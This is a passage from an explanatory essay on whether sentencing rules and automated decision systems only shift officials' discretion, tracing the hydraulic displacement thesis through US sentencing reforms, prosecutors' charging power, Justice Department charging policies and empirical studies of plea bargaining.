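# Where discretion goes when AI rules replace officials' judgment

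## What is official discretion, and why would removing it only move it?

Official discretion is an official's freedom to choose among the outcomes that the law permits in a case. A judge who may send a burglar to prison for any term up to ten years has a great deal of discretion, while a clerk who must refuse every form that arrives after the deadline has none. Governments have often tried to shrink this freedom, first with detailed rules and more recently with software that makes the decision or scores the person it concerns. An old objection holds that such reforms only move discretion, so that what an official loses at one stage of the process, someone else gains at another. Criminologists call this hydraulic displacement. The idea developed in arguments over criminal sentencing in the United States, mostly in the 1970s.

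### How a case passes from hand to hand

Adjudication means deciding what the law gives or demands in one person's case, such as whether a defendant is guilty or an applicant qualifies for a pension. Enforcement means looking for breaches of the law and acting on them. Most cases involve a chain of such decisions, usually with a different person making each one. After a burglary, the police detect the crime and choose whom to arrest, and a prosecutor chooses the charge. A jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides the facts, and the judge passes sentence. An appeal court or a parole board may later review the result. A disability benefit claim follows a similar path, but the applicant starts it. An assessor records what the applicant can and cannot do, a caseworker grants or refuses the money, and a tribunal hears any appeal. Judges, prosecutors, assessors and caseworkers are all front-line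 officials, meaning they deal with individual cases.

Each decision limits the next one but doesn't determine it. The encyclopedia entry *Sentencing* gives the example of a judge who imposes a five-year prison term. In some American states, nobody in the courtroom knows how long the offender will serve, because a parole board can order release after a small fraction of that term.

### Why reformers wanted rules

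For most of the twentieth century, American legislatures left sentencing largely to front-line officials. A statute set a high maximum, the judge chose any sentence beneath it, and the parole board decided how much of a prison term the offender would serve. This system, called indeterminate sentencing, was justified by the aim of rehabilitation. If prison was meant to cure people, somebody who knew the prisoner had to judge when the cure had worked. California went about as far as any state. An appointed board, the Adult Authority, set prison terms there instead of the judge, and did so later. The maximum for robbery was life, but of 522 armed robbers whom the board paroled in 1965, 439 had served five years or less and only three had served more than ten. These figures come from a paper by Sheldon Messinger and Phillip Johnson in the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's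 *Determinate Sentencing* (1978), the proceedings of a 1977 conference at Berkeley.

By then the faith behind the system had collapsed. Sanford Kadish, who introduced the Berkeley papers, listed the reasons. Prisons were not reforming prisoners, officials could not predict who would offend again, and prisoners despaired because nobody would tell them when they would be released. Sentences for similar crimes were also unjustly unequal, a complaint that Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, made famous.

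Frankel joined the bench in November 1965 and had to sentence someone within a week or two. Frankel (1986) recalled that nothing in law school had prepared him for it, and that almost none of his colleagues were better equipped. A convicted bank robber could receive anything from no prison time to 25 years, and the sentence depended more on the judge than on the robber. Frankel's 1973 book, *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" for a society that professes the rule of law. Frankel saw unequal sentences as a symptom. The underlying problem, as Berman explains in *Sentencing Guidelines*, was that legislatures had never decided what punishment was for, so each judge relied on a private sense of justice and never had to explain the result.

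Frankel also helped to measure the problem. Earlier studies had compared different judges deciding different cases, which made it hard to tell a harsh judge from a serious case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) avoided this difficulty by sending the same files to fifty federal judges in New York and neighbouring states. Twenty of the files came from real cases typical of those courts. In one, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In sixteen of the twenty, the judges disagreed on whether to imprison the defendant at all. Almost every judge was severe on some files and lenient on others, with no pattern that the researchers could find, so a few harsh judges could not account for the spread.

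The judges in this experiment never saw a defendant, and their decisions sent nobody to prison. Partridge and Eldridge considered these differences from real sentencing and still concluded that the judges' disagreement was a fair approximation of what happened in court. They also noted that prisoners rarely served their whole sentence, and that the parole board tended to use its own discretion in ways that softened the effect of the judges' disagreements.

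### Grids, minimums and bargains

Frankel's remedy was a permanent commission of experts that would write sentencing guidelines, which are rules that set a narrow range of sentences based on the offence and the offender's criminal record. Most guidelines take the form of a grid. The judge finds the row for the seriousness of the crime and the column for the offender's record, and the box where they meet gives the range. *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* (Miethe, 1987) explains that Minnesota, which created the first such commission in 1978, built its grid on those two facts and barred judges from using others. Minnesota's grid also determines whether the offender goes to prison or receives a suspended sentence. Congress followed in 1984 with a law that led to a federal grid of 258 boxes. Guidelines may be binding or advisory, and the federal ones were binding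 until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005.

A mandatory minimum is a blunter rule, in which a statute sets the lowest sentence a judge may give once a given charge is proved. If the minimum for carrying a gun during a drug deal is five years, the judge can give more but not less, whatever the circumstances of the crime.

Neither device restricts plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a concession. The prosecutor may drop or reduce charges (charge bargaining) or recommend a particular sentence to the judge (sentence bargaining). Norval Morris, a law school dean, told the Berkeley conference that in Detroit in the 1950s, men who had robbed with guns pleaded guilty to unarmed robbery because Michigan law set a long mandatory minimum sentence for armed robbery. This was so routine that the parole board would begin an interview by noting the conviction for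 unarmed robbery and then asking what calibre of gun the prisoner had used.

Whether one reads stories like this as evasion or mercy depends on how well rules can sort cases. Albert Alschuler, a law professor who also spoke at Berkeley, doubted that rules could sort them finely enough. A robber may carry a machine gun or point a finger inside a coat pocket. He may have planned the crime or only driven the car, and may have taken five cents or $100,000. A statute that gave each combination its own penalty would be as long as a criminal code. Frankel wanted guidelines to set the weight of each personal circumstance, so that it would not vary with the judge's taste, but he had not asked for identical sentences. Alschuler, whose quarrel with the reformers was about an official other than the judge, conceded that judges abuse discretion whenever they have it and thought the real question was how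 far to move towards fixed sentences.

### Where the hydraulic thesis comes from

The suspicion that officials would adapt to new sentencing laws is older than the reforms of the 1970s. In *Displaced Discretion*, Vance and Oleson (2014) trace it to Ohlin and Remington, who wrote in 1958 that criminal justice agencies tend to make "accommodative responses" to a changed sentencing structure so that they can keep doing their usual work.

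*A Consumers' Guide to Sentencing Reform* (Frase, 2018) sets out the reasoning of a 1976 essay in which Franklin Zimring warned that removing some officials' discretion can leave another's unchecked. Zimring argued that several institutions share the power to punish, and that the later ones moderate the earlier. Parole boards had two useful but unacknowledged functions. They let judges announce severe sentences in public and then quietly shortened them, and, as statewide bodies, they could even out differences between localities. If a reform abolishes parole release and ties judges to fixed sentences but leaves prosecutors free to choose the charge, no one can correct that choice. Zimring therefore suggested that "three discretions may be better than one", though the essay ended by calling the existing system intolerable.

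Alschuler (1978) made the longer case in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power*. The version he gave at Berkeley starts from four holders of power over punishment: legislatures, prosecutors' offices, courts, and correctional agencies such as parole boards. Reformers were taking discretion from courts and correctional agencies while ignoring prosecutors, who in Alschuler's view already had more influence on sentences than anyone. He then imagined the reform carried to its limit, with a code that defines every offence in detail and attaches one fixed sentence to each. Judges and parole boards have no choice left, but prosecutors may still swap one charge for another in exchange for a guilty plea. Prosecutors would then hold all the discretion over sentences, and it would be as wide and as lawless as before. Officials could give mercy under the old system, but under the new one, Alschuler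 wrote, "mercy would only be sold", because only defendants who gave up their right to a trial would benefit from the discretion.

He admitted that no reformer had proposed anything so pure, and that real statutes would have mixed effects. California's new law, for example, cut the maximum sentence for an armed robbery without injury or gunfire from life to five years, which gave prosecutors less to threaten defendants with. He stated his general thesis with similar caution, saying that suppressing an injustice at one point in the criminal process *may* cause a comparable injustice at another.

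The simile that gave the thesis its name is less careful than Zimring's and Alschuler's arguments. McCoy (1985), in *Determinate Sentencing, Plea Bargaining Bans, and Hydraulic Discretion in California*, recorded it when it was already in common use. It compares criminal justice to a set of hydraulic brakes. Pressing down at one point makes the fluid bulge out somewhere else, and discretion likewise "can never be extinguished" and only shifts to other parts of the system. Because brake fluid does not compress, the simile implies that the total amount of discretion stays the same, which is a stronger claim than either argument depends on.

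### Three claims in one

The thesis combines three claims: that some choice always remains, that this choice moves to a particular actor, and that the result is worse than before. Any one of these claims can be false even if another is true.

It is hard to deny that some choice always remains, because no legislature can foresee every robbery and somebody has to decide which rule covers a given act. But a loose definition of discretion makes the claim trivially true. *Sentencing* counts as discretion any choice that helps to determine punishment, including the legislature's choice of the rule itself, so by that definition a new rule could never abolish discretion. If discretion means an official's freedom within a case, the amount can fall, and the interesting question is by how much. Miethe notes that people also call the hydraulic effect "zero-sum", which implies that the amount does not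 fall at all.

For years, most researchers assumed that the choice moves to a particular actor, usually the prosecutor. This is a factual claim, and Miethe gave several reasons why it might be false. Prosecutors still need evidence for the charges they bring. They deal every day with the same judges and defence lawyers, who can make their work harder, and they may expect regulators to restrict their own powers next. Many guidelines are voluntary and leave judges so much discretion that little of it has to move. Discretion might also move to police officers or defence lawyers. Johnson told Alschuler that a bargain strengthens both parties to it, and Alschuler partly accepted the point.

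Power can also move without anyone changing their behaviour. If a judge loses the ability to soften the outcome, the prosecutor's charging decision does more to determine it, even if the prosecutor charges exactly as before. A researcher who counted only how often prosecutors reduced charges would miss this displacement.

Whether the result is worse than before depends on what one wants from the process. Alschuler thought prosecutors were poorly placed to exercise discretion because they use it less openly than judges, with less information, and often to avoid the work of a trial or to win a conviction they could not have proved. A prosecutor in the Berkeley audience replied that giving prosecutors more power was not a bad thing, since too few violent offenders were going to prison. Morris agreed that bargaining could frustrate reform but did not think reform had to wait until bargaining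 was under control. Alschuler himself allowed that fixed sentences "may not always make things worse". Four decades later, Frase found that some reforms had amply confirmed Zimring's fears while others had brought modest improvements.

Each claim should be tested first on sentencing, because sentencing reforms have a long record, and then on automated systems. Automated systems raise the same questions about a different pair of people: the front-line official whose judgment the software replaces, and the system designer. The system designer is anyone who determines how the system makes decisions, whether a minister, an agency employee or a vendor.

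## How does a prosecutor come to control a sentence the judge imposes?

Judges still imposed sentences after the federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987, but prosecutors gained indirect influence over the outcome. They supplied much of what went into the judge's calculation, and they could work out beforehand how each item would change the sentence.

### The charge sets the range

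Before the guidelines, the charge did little to determine how long a defendant spent in prison. Judges had the wide choice that Frankel complained of, and Schulhofer and Nagel point out in *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (1989) that many federal prisoners served only about a third of their terms. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 ended parole for people sentenced under the new rules. It also required the Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, to keep each prison range narrow. The top could exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater, so a range that began at 60 months had to end by 75. The judge had to stay inside the range unless the case had some important feature that the Commission had not adequately considered.

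Charges had always affected sentences, as *The Arc of the Pendulum* (Stith, 2008) acknowledges, but a judge with wide discretion could make up for a charge that seemed too harsh or too lenient. Once the Sentencing Commission had published the consequences of every charge, a prosecutor could look them up before filing, and the judge could do much less about them. Prosecutors also have many charges to choose from, because federal criminal law is broad and its offences overlap. *The Decline and Potential Collapse of Federal Guideline Sentencing* (Robinson, 1996) adds that Congress made the choice of charge matter more by passing harsh mandatory minimums for drug crimes.

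The need for evidence and the supply of available charges both limit the prosecutor's choice. Gleeson, a federal trial judge in New York, thought charge bargains were imprecise, because drug and violent crimes often have few lesser counts to substitute, and a lesser count sets only a maximum sentence, not the exact one. Courts impose few limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion*, a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must produce "clear evidence" that the policy had both a discriminatory purpose and effect. Judges start by presuming that officials have done their duty properly.

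### Sentencing the "real offence"

The system's designers knew that guidelines might simply shift discretion from judges to prosecutors, a fear among critics that a Senate report recorded in 1983. Their answer was real offence sentencing. Its best-known defender was Stephen Breyer, who had worked on sentencing reform as a Senate aide and then joined the first Commission. Under this approach, the judge starts with the crime of conviction and adds the aggravating facts of what the defendant actually did, whether or not the prosecutor charged them.

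If a man sells cocaine five times as part of one business and pleads guilty to a single sale, the judge must still count the drugs from the other four, so the prosecutor concedes little by dropping those charges. Breyer hoped the sentence would then depend on a judgment the Commission had made in advance, with no particular defendant in mind. The Commission relied heavily on things people can count, such as the weight of the drugs or the money lost, to keep the facts easy to establish.

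Stith calls this approach paradoxical, since the Commission tried to restrain prosecutors by putting more restraints on judges. It had little alternative, because it belonged to the judicial branch and had no authority over prosecutors, who work for the executive. Stith also thinks the Justice Department would very likely have stopped supporting the guidelines if they had bound its own lawyers directly.

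The rule had gaps even as written. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution*, part of its manual for prosecutors, compares two defendants who could each face five counts and plead guilty to one. If the counts are for fraud, the judge still takes into account all the money in the scheme. If they are for bank robbery, the other four robberies don't affect the guideline range unless the plea agreement mentions them. The judge also cannot exceed the statutory maximum for the crime of conviction, whatever the defendant actually did, and a mandatory minimum binds the judge only if the prosecutor has charged the offence that carries it.

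The larger difficulty was finding out what the defendant had done. An American judge relies on the two sides for evidence, and once they have made a deal, neither has any reason to volunteer a fact that would upset it. The Commission therefore turned to the probation officer, a court employee who had previously given the judge a history of the defendant and a summary of each side's story. Probation officers now had to establish a single version of the facts and calculate the guideline range from it. In the early years, defence lawyers complained that they faced a third adversary in the courtroom, which suggests that some officers took the job seriously. But relations between probation officers and prosecutors varied greatly by district.

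Judges could also reject a plea agreement if the remaining charges did not reflect the seriousness of the crime, and the lawyers' agreed facts did not bind them. A case from Washington State, which had a similar system, shows how a judge could use such powers. Ralph Blakely pleaded guilty to kidnapping his wife, and nobody alleged the aggravating facts that would have lengthened his sentence. The judge, who knew about the well-publicised case, raised them himself, ordered the prosecutor to present evidence, and increased the sentence after a three-day hearing. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this violated Blakely's right to a jury trial, and the same reasoning led it to make the federal guidelines advisory a year later. Judges' strongest check on plea bargains, increasing a sentence based on facts they had found themselves, was therefore unconstitutional in a mandatory system.

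### Bargaining over facts and cooperation

With real offence sentencing, lawyers could also negotiate over the facts of the offence, which is called fact bargaining. If the weight of the drugs fixes the sentencing range, a prosecutor can offer to report a smaller weight than the witnesses described. The lawyers might also leave out a gun, or agree that the defendant played only a minor part. Tony Garoppolo, whom Stith quotes, wrote that even Mother Teresa would feel tempted to misstate facts if she became a federal prosecutor, because a lower calculation could secure a guilty plea.

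Prosecutors also controlled the broadest exception to the guidelines. If a defendant had given "substantial assistance" in the prosecution of someone else, the government could file a 5K1 motion, named after the section that authorised it. The motion let the judge decide how far below the guideline range to set the sentence, but the prosecutor chose whether to file it. Stith writes that for most defendants who did not cooperate, the guidelines were effectively mandatory.

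A judge under these rules might therefore sympathize with two defendants but be able to show leniency to only one. Defendants could still receive mercy, but they now had to offer the prosecutor something in exchange, much as Alschuler had predicted in 1978.

### What a threatened sentence is worth

When the guidelines took effect, about 85% of federal convictions already came from guilty pleas. Most defendants therefore never learn what sentence they would have received after a trial and have to estimate it when they weigh an offer. Pleading guilty can shorten a sentence to some extent under the guidelines, because a defendant who accepts responsibility can qualify for a lower range. The prosecutor's choice of charge can make the difference between the plea and trial sentences much larger.

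A simple model shows how. Suppose a defendant cares only about the expected number of months in prison. The longest plea offer he will accept is then:

**chance of conviction at trial × sentence after conviction at trial**

If a defendant has a 70% chance of conviction and expects 36 months if he loses at trial, his expected sentence is 0.7 × 36, or about 25 months. He will turn down any longer offer. Now suppose his conduct also fits a charge with a mandatory minimum of 120 months, and the prosecutor files that charge instead. His expected sentence becomes 0.7 × 120, or 84 months. The defendant, the judge and the strength of the case are the same, but the longest offer he will accept has more than tripled. An offer of 60 months now looks like a good deal, although it is two years longer than the 36 months he expected if he lost at trial on the first charge.

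A heavy charge can also make up for a weak case. A defendant threatened with 120 months still has reason to accept a plea of up to 36 months when the chance of conviction is only 30%. That is the same sentence he would expect if he were certain to be convicted on the lighter charge.

Whoever picks the charge therefore largely determines the plea. This depends on the judge's loss of discretion. If the judge could still give 36 months on the heavier charge, and the defendant expected that, the longest offer the defendant would accept would fall back to 25 months.

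The model ignores risk aversion and the cost of a trial, both of which raise the longest sentence a defendant would accept. Many defendants would take a longer certain sentence to avoid the chance of a very long one, and a trial costs money even for a defendant who wins. The model also ignores weak evidence, which can lower the longest acceptable offer because a heavier charge usually requires the prosecutor to prove something extra, such as a larger quantity of drugs. If there is a 40% chance that the jury convicts on the heavy charge and a 30% chance that it convicts only on the light one, the expected sentence is 0.4 × 120 + 0.3 × 36, or about 59 months rather than 84. Finally, the model gives only the maximum a defendant would accept. A prosecutor with a crowded docket may settle for much less, and still has to find a lawful combination of charges and facts that produces the agreed sentence.

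### How often did lawyers evade the guidelines?

Stephen Schulhofer, a law professor, and Ilene Nagel, a member of the Sentencing Commission, looked for these bargains in the guidelines' first fifteen months, before the Supreme Court upheld the system in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). They interviewed people in four federal jurisdictions and concluded that lawyers complied with the guidelines in most cases. In an "identifiable minority," lawyers got around them by reducing charges, bargaining over facts, or agreeing on a guideline factor such as the defendant's role. Some bargained over the date of the crime. The guidelines covered only crimes committed after they took effect, so an earlier date could take a case outside them.

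Schulhofer and Nagel thought the reform had brought considerable order to charging and bargaining, but they called the sentencing discretion left to prosecutors "enormous". Neither finding supports a national estimate, because they did not choose the four places at random and described their work as exploratory. The period was also unusual, since the federal system was in disarray until the Supreme Court ruled. Nagel belonged to the body whose rules the study assessed, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable finding.

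The two continued their fieldwork from 1989 to 1993 (Lynch 2019). Criminal Legal News cites pre-2005 research that found lawyers circumvented the guidelines in 20 to 30% of cases. It also reports that the law professor Thea Johnson found in 2019 that hidden departures from the guidelines were still common in federal courts, as were "fictional pleas", in which a defendant admits to a crime that both sides know did not happen.

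Official records can miss bargains between prosecutors and defense lawyers. If the lawyers agree to report only half the real quantity of drugs, the judge sentences within the range for that half, and the Commission's data count the sentence as following the guidelines. Stith therefore argues that nobody can tell from such data how far judges and lawyers complied. Interviews can uncover bargains that were never recorded, although they depend on what people are willing to admit.

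The rate of evasion is also an imperfect measure of prosecutors' power. Evasion usually needs a willing defence lawyer and a judge who doesn't look too closely, so they share responsibility for it. The rate also excludes prosecutors who file the heaviest charge and report every fact accurately.

### From the local office to Washington

Most writing on the guidelines is about the conflict between judges and prosecutors. *Federal Sentencing in 2007* (Stith and Richman, 2008) draws attention to a second conflict, between Washington and the local prosecutors' offices. Ninety-four of these offices bring the bulk of federal cases. Each is headed by a US Attorney whom the president appoints, traditionally with a good deal of advice from local politicians. The offices are nearly a century older than the Justice Department, and for most of their history Washington left routine charging to them. The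 department published its first general statement on prosecutors' discretion only in 1980, and even then it advised prosecutors against recommending sentences in most cases.

Richman explains that headquarters might want more control over prosecutors because one who has threatened the longest possible sentence may start to trade years in prison for a higher conviction rate or a lighter workload. This is hard to detect from Washington. The guidelines made control easier by attaching a number to almost every charge, so headquarters could order prosecutors to choose the charge with the highest number. For this reason, Richman describes the guidelines as a tool of hierarchical control. Stith is less sure of the motive. Officials may have wanted uniform sentences, or taken the opportunity to centralise power, or both.

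While Congress was still debating the 1984 Act, Justice Department officials promised to issue instructions that would limit prosecutors' discretion. One of them, Ronald Gainer, later told Robinson that they did so because people believed at the time that prosecutors' decisions varied even more than judges' did. The department issued a handbook on the day the guidelines took effect. In March 1989 Attorney General Richard Thornburgh told prosecutors to charge "the most serious, readily provable offense", a rule that later attorneys general have adopted or softened. Prosecutors could not bargain charges away unless they doubted that they could prove them, and they could agree only to accurate facts. In 1992 the department also required a supervisor to approve every plea agreement.

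In 1993, Janet Reno loosened the rule, allowing prosecutors to assess in each case whether the guideline sentence for a charge was proportionate to what the defendant had done. Senator Orrin Hatch protested that this left them free to replace Congress's view of a fair punishment with their own. Reno replied that she had only clarified the policy. Robinson sided with Hatch, and observed that prosecutors could now consider everything judges could consider before the guidelines. On that reading, Reno's instructions are close to a textbook case of hydraulic displacement, because they gave prosecutors the considerations that the Act had taken away from judges. However, the instructions don't show how often prosecutors used this freedom.

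The policy has since alternated between strict and relaxed versions, mostly with changes of president. John Ashcroft returned to the strict version in 2003, after Congress had told the department to monitor both its own lawyers' sentencing arguments and judges' decisions. Eric Holder relaxed it in a memo that NACDL's *DOJ on Sentencing* dates to May 2010. Jeff Sessions restored it in May 2017, and the law firm Troutman notes that the Biden administration rescinded his memo in January 2021, during its second week in office. In December 2022, Merrick Garland's Department of Justice again required an individual assessment in every case.

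Garland's drug policy shows how much of a sentence the Department of Justice can decide through charging alone. The department told prosecutors not to charge the quantity that triggers a mandatory minimum if the defendant met a list of conditions, such as having used no violence and having no significant ties to a cartel. When prosecutors did charge a minimum for crack cocaine, the department's manual required them to use the larger quantities that Congress had set for powder. Fewer defendants would therefore face mandatory minimums, without any new law from Congress.

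The Department of Justice (2025) reversed this in January 2025 with an interim memo that brought back the strict formula. Two weeks later, on 5 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued the permanent version, *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (Department of Justice, 2025). It requires prosecutors to charge and pursue the most serious offence they can readily prove, "in the absence of unusual facts". Seriousness depends on whether the charge carries the death penalty or the most significant mandatory minimum, and on the length of the guideline sentence. President Trump removed Bondi in April 2026 (ABA Journal, 2026), but in August 2026 the Department of Justice's *Select Publications*, its list of the attorney general's policies, still included her memo and showed no later general policy on charging. The online manual still printed Garland's instructions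 on mandatory minimums that month, although Bondi had rescinded them.

Bondi's memo forbids prosecutors to use charges "to exert leverage to induce a guilty plea". In the model above, that ban changes nothing, because a defendant who faces 120 months will accept up to 84 whether the prosecutor filed the charge to frighten him or to obey the attorney general. The memo also bars prosecutors from dropping charges for a bargain that fails to reflect how serious the conduct seemed at the outset. That rule could weaken the threat, because prosecutors who obeyed it strictly would have much less to offer.

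How far power has moved to Washington depends partly on who grants the exceptions. Under the 2025 memo, a US Attorney or a supervisor they name can approve a departure from the rule, as long as the reasons are recorded in the file. Headquarters therefore sets the default, and local managers keep most of the power to depart from it. Headquarters watches immigration cases more closely, and requires an urgent report whenever a local office declines to prosecute one. It also keeps adding narrower instructions. In October 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*, the department gave prosecutors a new list of factors to weigh in corporate fraud cases, including any connection with immigration offences. Defendants cannot enforce any of this in court, since the 2025 memo states that it gives them no rights.

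Stith doubts that prosecutors ever followed such orders fully, and thinks the result would have been intolerably rigid if they had. She suggests that full compliance might have moved discretion again, to the law enforcement agents who handle a case before any prosecutor sees it. For example, an undercover agent can in effect choose the mandatory minimum by deciding whether to make one more drug purchase before the arrest.

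## How much discretion did sentencing reforms move?

Testing the hydraulic thesis on sentencing requires records that begin with the prosecutor's first charge and cover cases from before and after a reform. Few courts can provide them. Researchers have credited guidelines with making sentences more uniform in many studies, but most sentencing data begin at conviction, after the bargaining is over, so they can't show whether the old inequality disappeared or moved to an earlier stage. When Vance and Oleson published their test in 2014, they could name only a handful of others.

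### Did prosecutors bargain more?

Minnesota is a strong test of whether discretion moves, because its sentencing guidelines gave judges a narrow range, settled which offenders went to prison, and put no limits on prosecutors. Miethe compared felons convicted in eight counties, which handled more than 60% of the state's felony cases, across three periods: the 1978 fiscal year, the first eighteen months of the guidelines (labelled 1980), and the twelve months after that (labelled 1982).

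| | 1978 | 1980 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felons in the sample | 1,273 | 1,369 | 1,738 |
| Charge dismissed in a plea deal | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| Charge reduced in a plea deal | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Deal over the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any plea bargain | 76% | 65% | 75% |
| Average severity of the top charge filed (1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |

Miethe reasoned that if prosecutors were using their new power to extract guilty pleas, they would bargain more often and file heavier initial charges to give themselves more to concede. Instead, charge reductions became rarer and the average initial charge hardly changed. Deals over the sentence also became rarer, partly because the grid now largely fixed the prison terms of about a fifth of felons and left lawyers little to negotiate. Only dismissals rose, and they did not rise until 1982.

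Prosecutors were about three times as likely to reduce a charge when the offender's original charge and record pointed to prison under the grid. The same was true of comparable cases in 1978, before the grid existed, so the pattern does not prove displacement, though it would seem to in data from the later years alone.

Miethe was more interested in who received bargains than in how many there were. If prosecutors had gained the judges' freedom to favour some defendants over others, race, sex, employment and marital status should have become better predictors of a deal. On the whole, they did not. Unemployed felons did become less likely to get a sentence deal, by about 11 percentage points in 1982. But felons who fitted the stereotype of a dangerous offender (male, non-white, single and unemployed) had been 17 points less likely to get one in 1978, and that disadvantage disappeared. Miethe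 concluded that the displacement of discretion from judges to prosecutors is not inevitable.

However, his main test measures fairness more than power. If prosecutors had gained a great deal of control over sentences but used it evenly, the role of race or employment would not have changed.

The averages also don't show a large change in Ramsey County, which contains St Paul. In 1978, adjusting for the features of the case, felons there were about 14 points more likely than felons outside the two big cities to have a charge dismissed, and about 14 points more likely to get a sentence deal. By 1982 they were 37 points more likely to have a charge dismissed and 54 points less likely to get a sentence deal. Lawyers in St Paul seem to have replaced sentence deals with charge dismissals. A sentence deal needs the judge's cooperation, while dismissing a charge is mostly up to the prosecutor, so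 this is roughly the pattern to expect if discretion moved from judges to prosecutors in the county. The change may have another cause, though, since prosecutors in the big cities were adopting their own plea-bargaining policies at about the same time.

Ohio's guidelines, which took effect in July 1996, were much looser than Minnesota's. For a first-degree felony, a Minnesota judge could choose between 44 and 52 months, while an Ohio judge could choose between 36 and 120. Wooldredge and Griffin (2005), in *Displaced Discretion Under Ohio Sentencing Guidelines*, therefore had reason to expect no more displacement than Miethe had found. They studied 5,648 suspects in 24 counties, comparing people indicted in the year before the guidelines with people indicted in 1997, after lawyers had had six months to learn the new rules. Because they started from indictments, their sample included cases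 that prosecutors later dropped, which Miethe's sample of convicted felons left out.

Four of the five outcomes Wooldredge and Griffin examined did not change significantly. Prosecutors indicted people for the most serious felonies, dropped all charges, made plea agreements, and dropped some charges in those agreements about as often as before. Defendants who pleaded guilty under an agreement did become more likely to have a charge reduced, an effect Wooldredge and Griffin called modest. One significant result in five is thin evidence, and it fits the theory poorly because the increase came under the looser system and not the stricter one. The extra reductions did not depend on defendants' personal characteristics. *(Un)anticipated Effects of Sentencing Reform on the Disparate Treatment of Defendants*, a companion study of 24 Ohio jurisdictions by Wooldredge, Griffin and Rauschenberg, also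 found few substantive changes, some of which narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants.

The biggest increase in plea bargaining was in Indiana. Vance and Oleson, citing a 1983 study by Hewitt and Clear, report that it rose from 62.4% of cases to 78.4% when the state replaced indeterminate sentences with fixed ones. That 16-point rise is large, but the raw rates don't show what caused it. Miethe warned that prosecutors also bargain more when crime rises and their caseloads grow.

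Washington, DC, introduced voluntary guidelines in June 2004, and within a few years judges were following them in about 90% of cases. The court samples recorded only convictions and sentences, so Vance looked up the original charges by hand for a 2009 dissertation covering 881 felony convictions. In non-drug cases, Vance and Oleson found that prosecutors reduced the seriousness of the charge 29% of the time before the guidelines and 32% afterwards. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate shift. They are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about ten.

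Prosecutors also filed more felony charges in these cases, an average of 2.5 per defendant instead of 2.0, and dropped more, 1.5 instead of 1.0. In every group, the average number dropped was one less than the average number filed, so the increase in dropped charges is not separate evidence that prosecutors were padding charges to bargain them away. The change was clearer in drug cases, where the share with a reduced charge rose from 53% to 68% and the average sentence fell from 16 months to 12. Vance and Oleson concluded that prosecutors had made minor adjustments and that displacement was not a significant phenomenon in the court.

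### What is a bargain worth?

All these studies count bargains, so a deal that saves a defendant two weeks counts as much as one that saves ten years. Suppose prosecutors reduce the charges of 30 in every 100 defendants, saving each of them one month in prison. After a reform, they reduce the charges of only 20, but save each of them a year. The rate of bargaining has fallen by a third, while the prison time that depends on these decisions has risen from 30 months to 240.

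Piehl and Bushway (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Charge Bargaining*, proposed a measure that would detect the difference. They called it the value of the bargain:

**sentence predicted from the original charge − sentence predicted from the charge of conviction**

The predictions come from a statistical model of how sentences in a court vary with the offence of conviction, the criminal record and other facts about the case. The researcher runs the model twice for each defendant, changing only the charge. If the model predicts 48 months for a defendant on a robbery charge and 12 months on the theft he admits to, the bargain reduces his predicted sentence by 36 months.

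Piehl and Bushway applied this method to two counties in Maryland, where the guidelines were voluntary, and one in Washington State, where judges normally had to follow them. Prosecutors bargained more often in Maryland, but their bargains changed sentences more in Washington. The hydraulic thesis predicts this, because a judge bound by a grid can do less to offset the charge. But the counties can differ in ways besides their guidelines, and the comparison doesn't cover sentencing before the guidelines took effect. The data on crimes and criminal records were also only rough.

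The measure is useful because it ignores reductions that exist only on paper. It can also register a change even if prosecutors behave as they always have, because a grid raises the value of a bargain by tying the sentence more closely to the charge. Its serious weakness is that it treats the original charge as accurate. If prosecutors start to file inflated charges and then drop them, the measured value of the bargain goes up although nobody's sentence has changed.

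Vance returned to the DC records with Bushway, Oleson and Richmond (2019) in *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, applying the new measure to 266 sentences from before the guidelines and 263 from afterwards. The rate of bargaining was the same in both periods, but the value of the bargain was slightly larger under the guidelines. The dissertation behind Vance and Oleson's paper had already tried the method. Outside drug cases, it found that bargaining shortened sentences by an average of 1.2% before the guidelines and 2.3% afterwards. In drug cases the average fell from about 1.3% to 0.1%, although charge reductions had become much more common. A researcher who counted bargains would conclude that prosecutors gained influence only in drug cases, but the value of the bargains suggests that they lost influence there and gained it elsewhere. The changes are small on either measure.

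Neither measure includes the judge. In 2008 the criminologist Rodney Engen asked whether prosecutors' control over sentences had grown relative to judges'. Suppose that before a reform, the prosecutor's choice of charge could change a typical sentence by 10 months and the judge's own choice could change it by 60. The reform cuts the judge's range to 8 months and leaves the prosecutor's at 10. The rate and value of bargains stay the same, but discretion has shifted by Engen's test because the prosecutor now has more influence over the sentence than the judge.

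With a range of only eight months for a serious felony, Minnesota's judges almost certainly lost some discretion relative to prosecutors, however flat Miethe's figures are. But the prosecutor in this example gained nothing in absolute terms. The judge lost 52 months of choice, and the people who wrote the grid made that choice in advance for every case. Stith notes that early researchers on the federal guidelines studied this same transfer, from judges to the Sentencing Commission, and that researchers turned to prosecutors only later. The brake-fluid simile doesn't cover this transfer, because nobody exercises that discretion in the individual case anymore.

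Applying Engen's test properly requires knowing how far each official could move sentences before and after a reform. For North Carolina, that information exists only for the period after the reform. Wright and Engen's *The Effects of Depth and Distance in a Criminal Code on Charging* found that prosecutors there reduced charges in roughly half of all felony cases that ended in conviction, with a large effect on average sentences. Prosecutors clearly had a great deal of control under the state's rules, but without matching figures from earlier years, nobody can say how much of that control came from the rules.

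### Mandatory minimums

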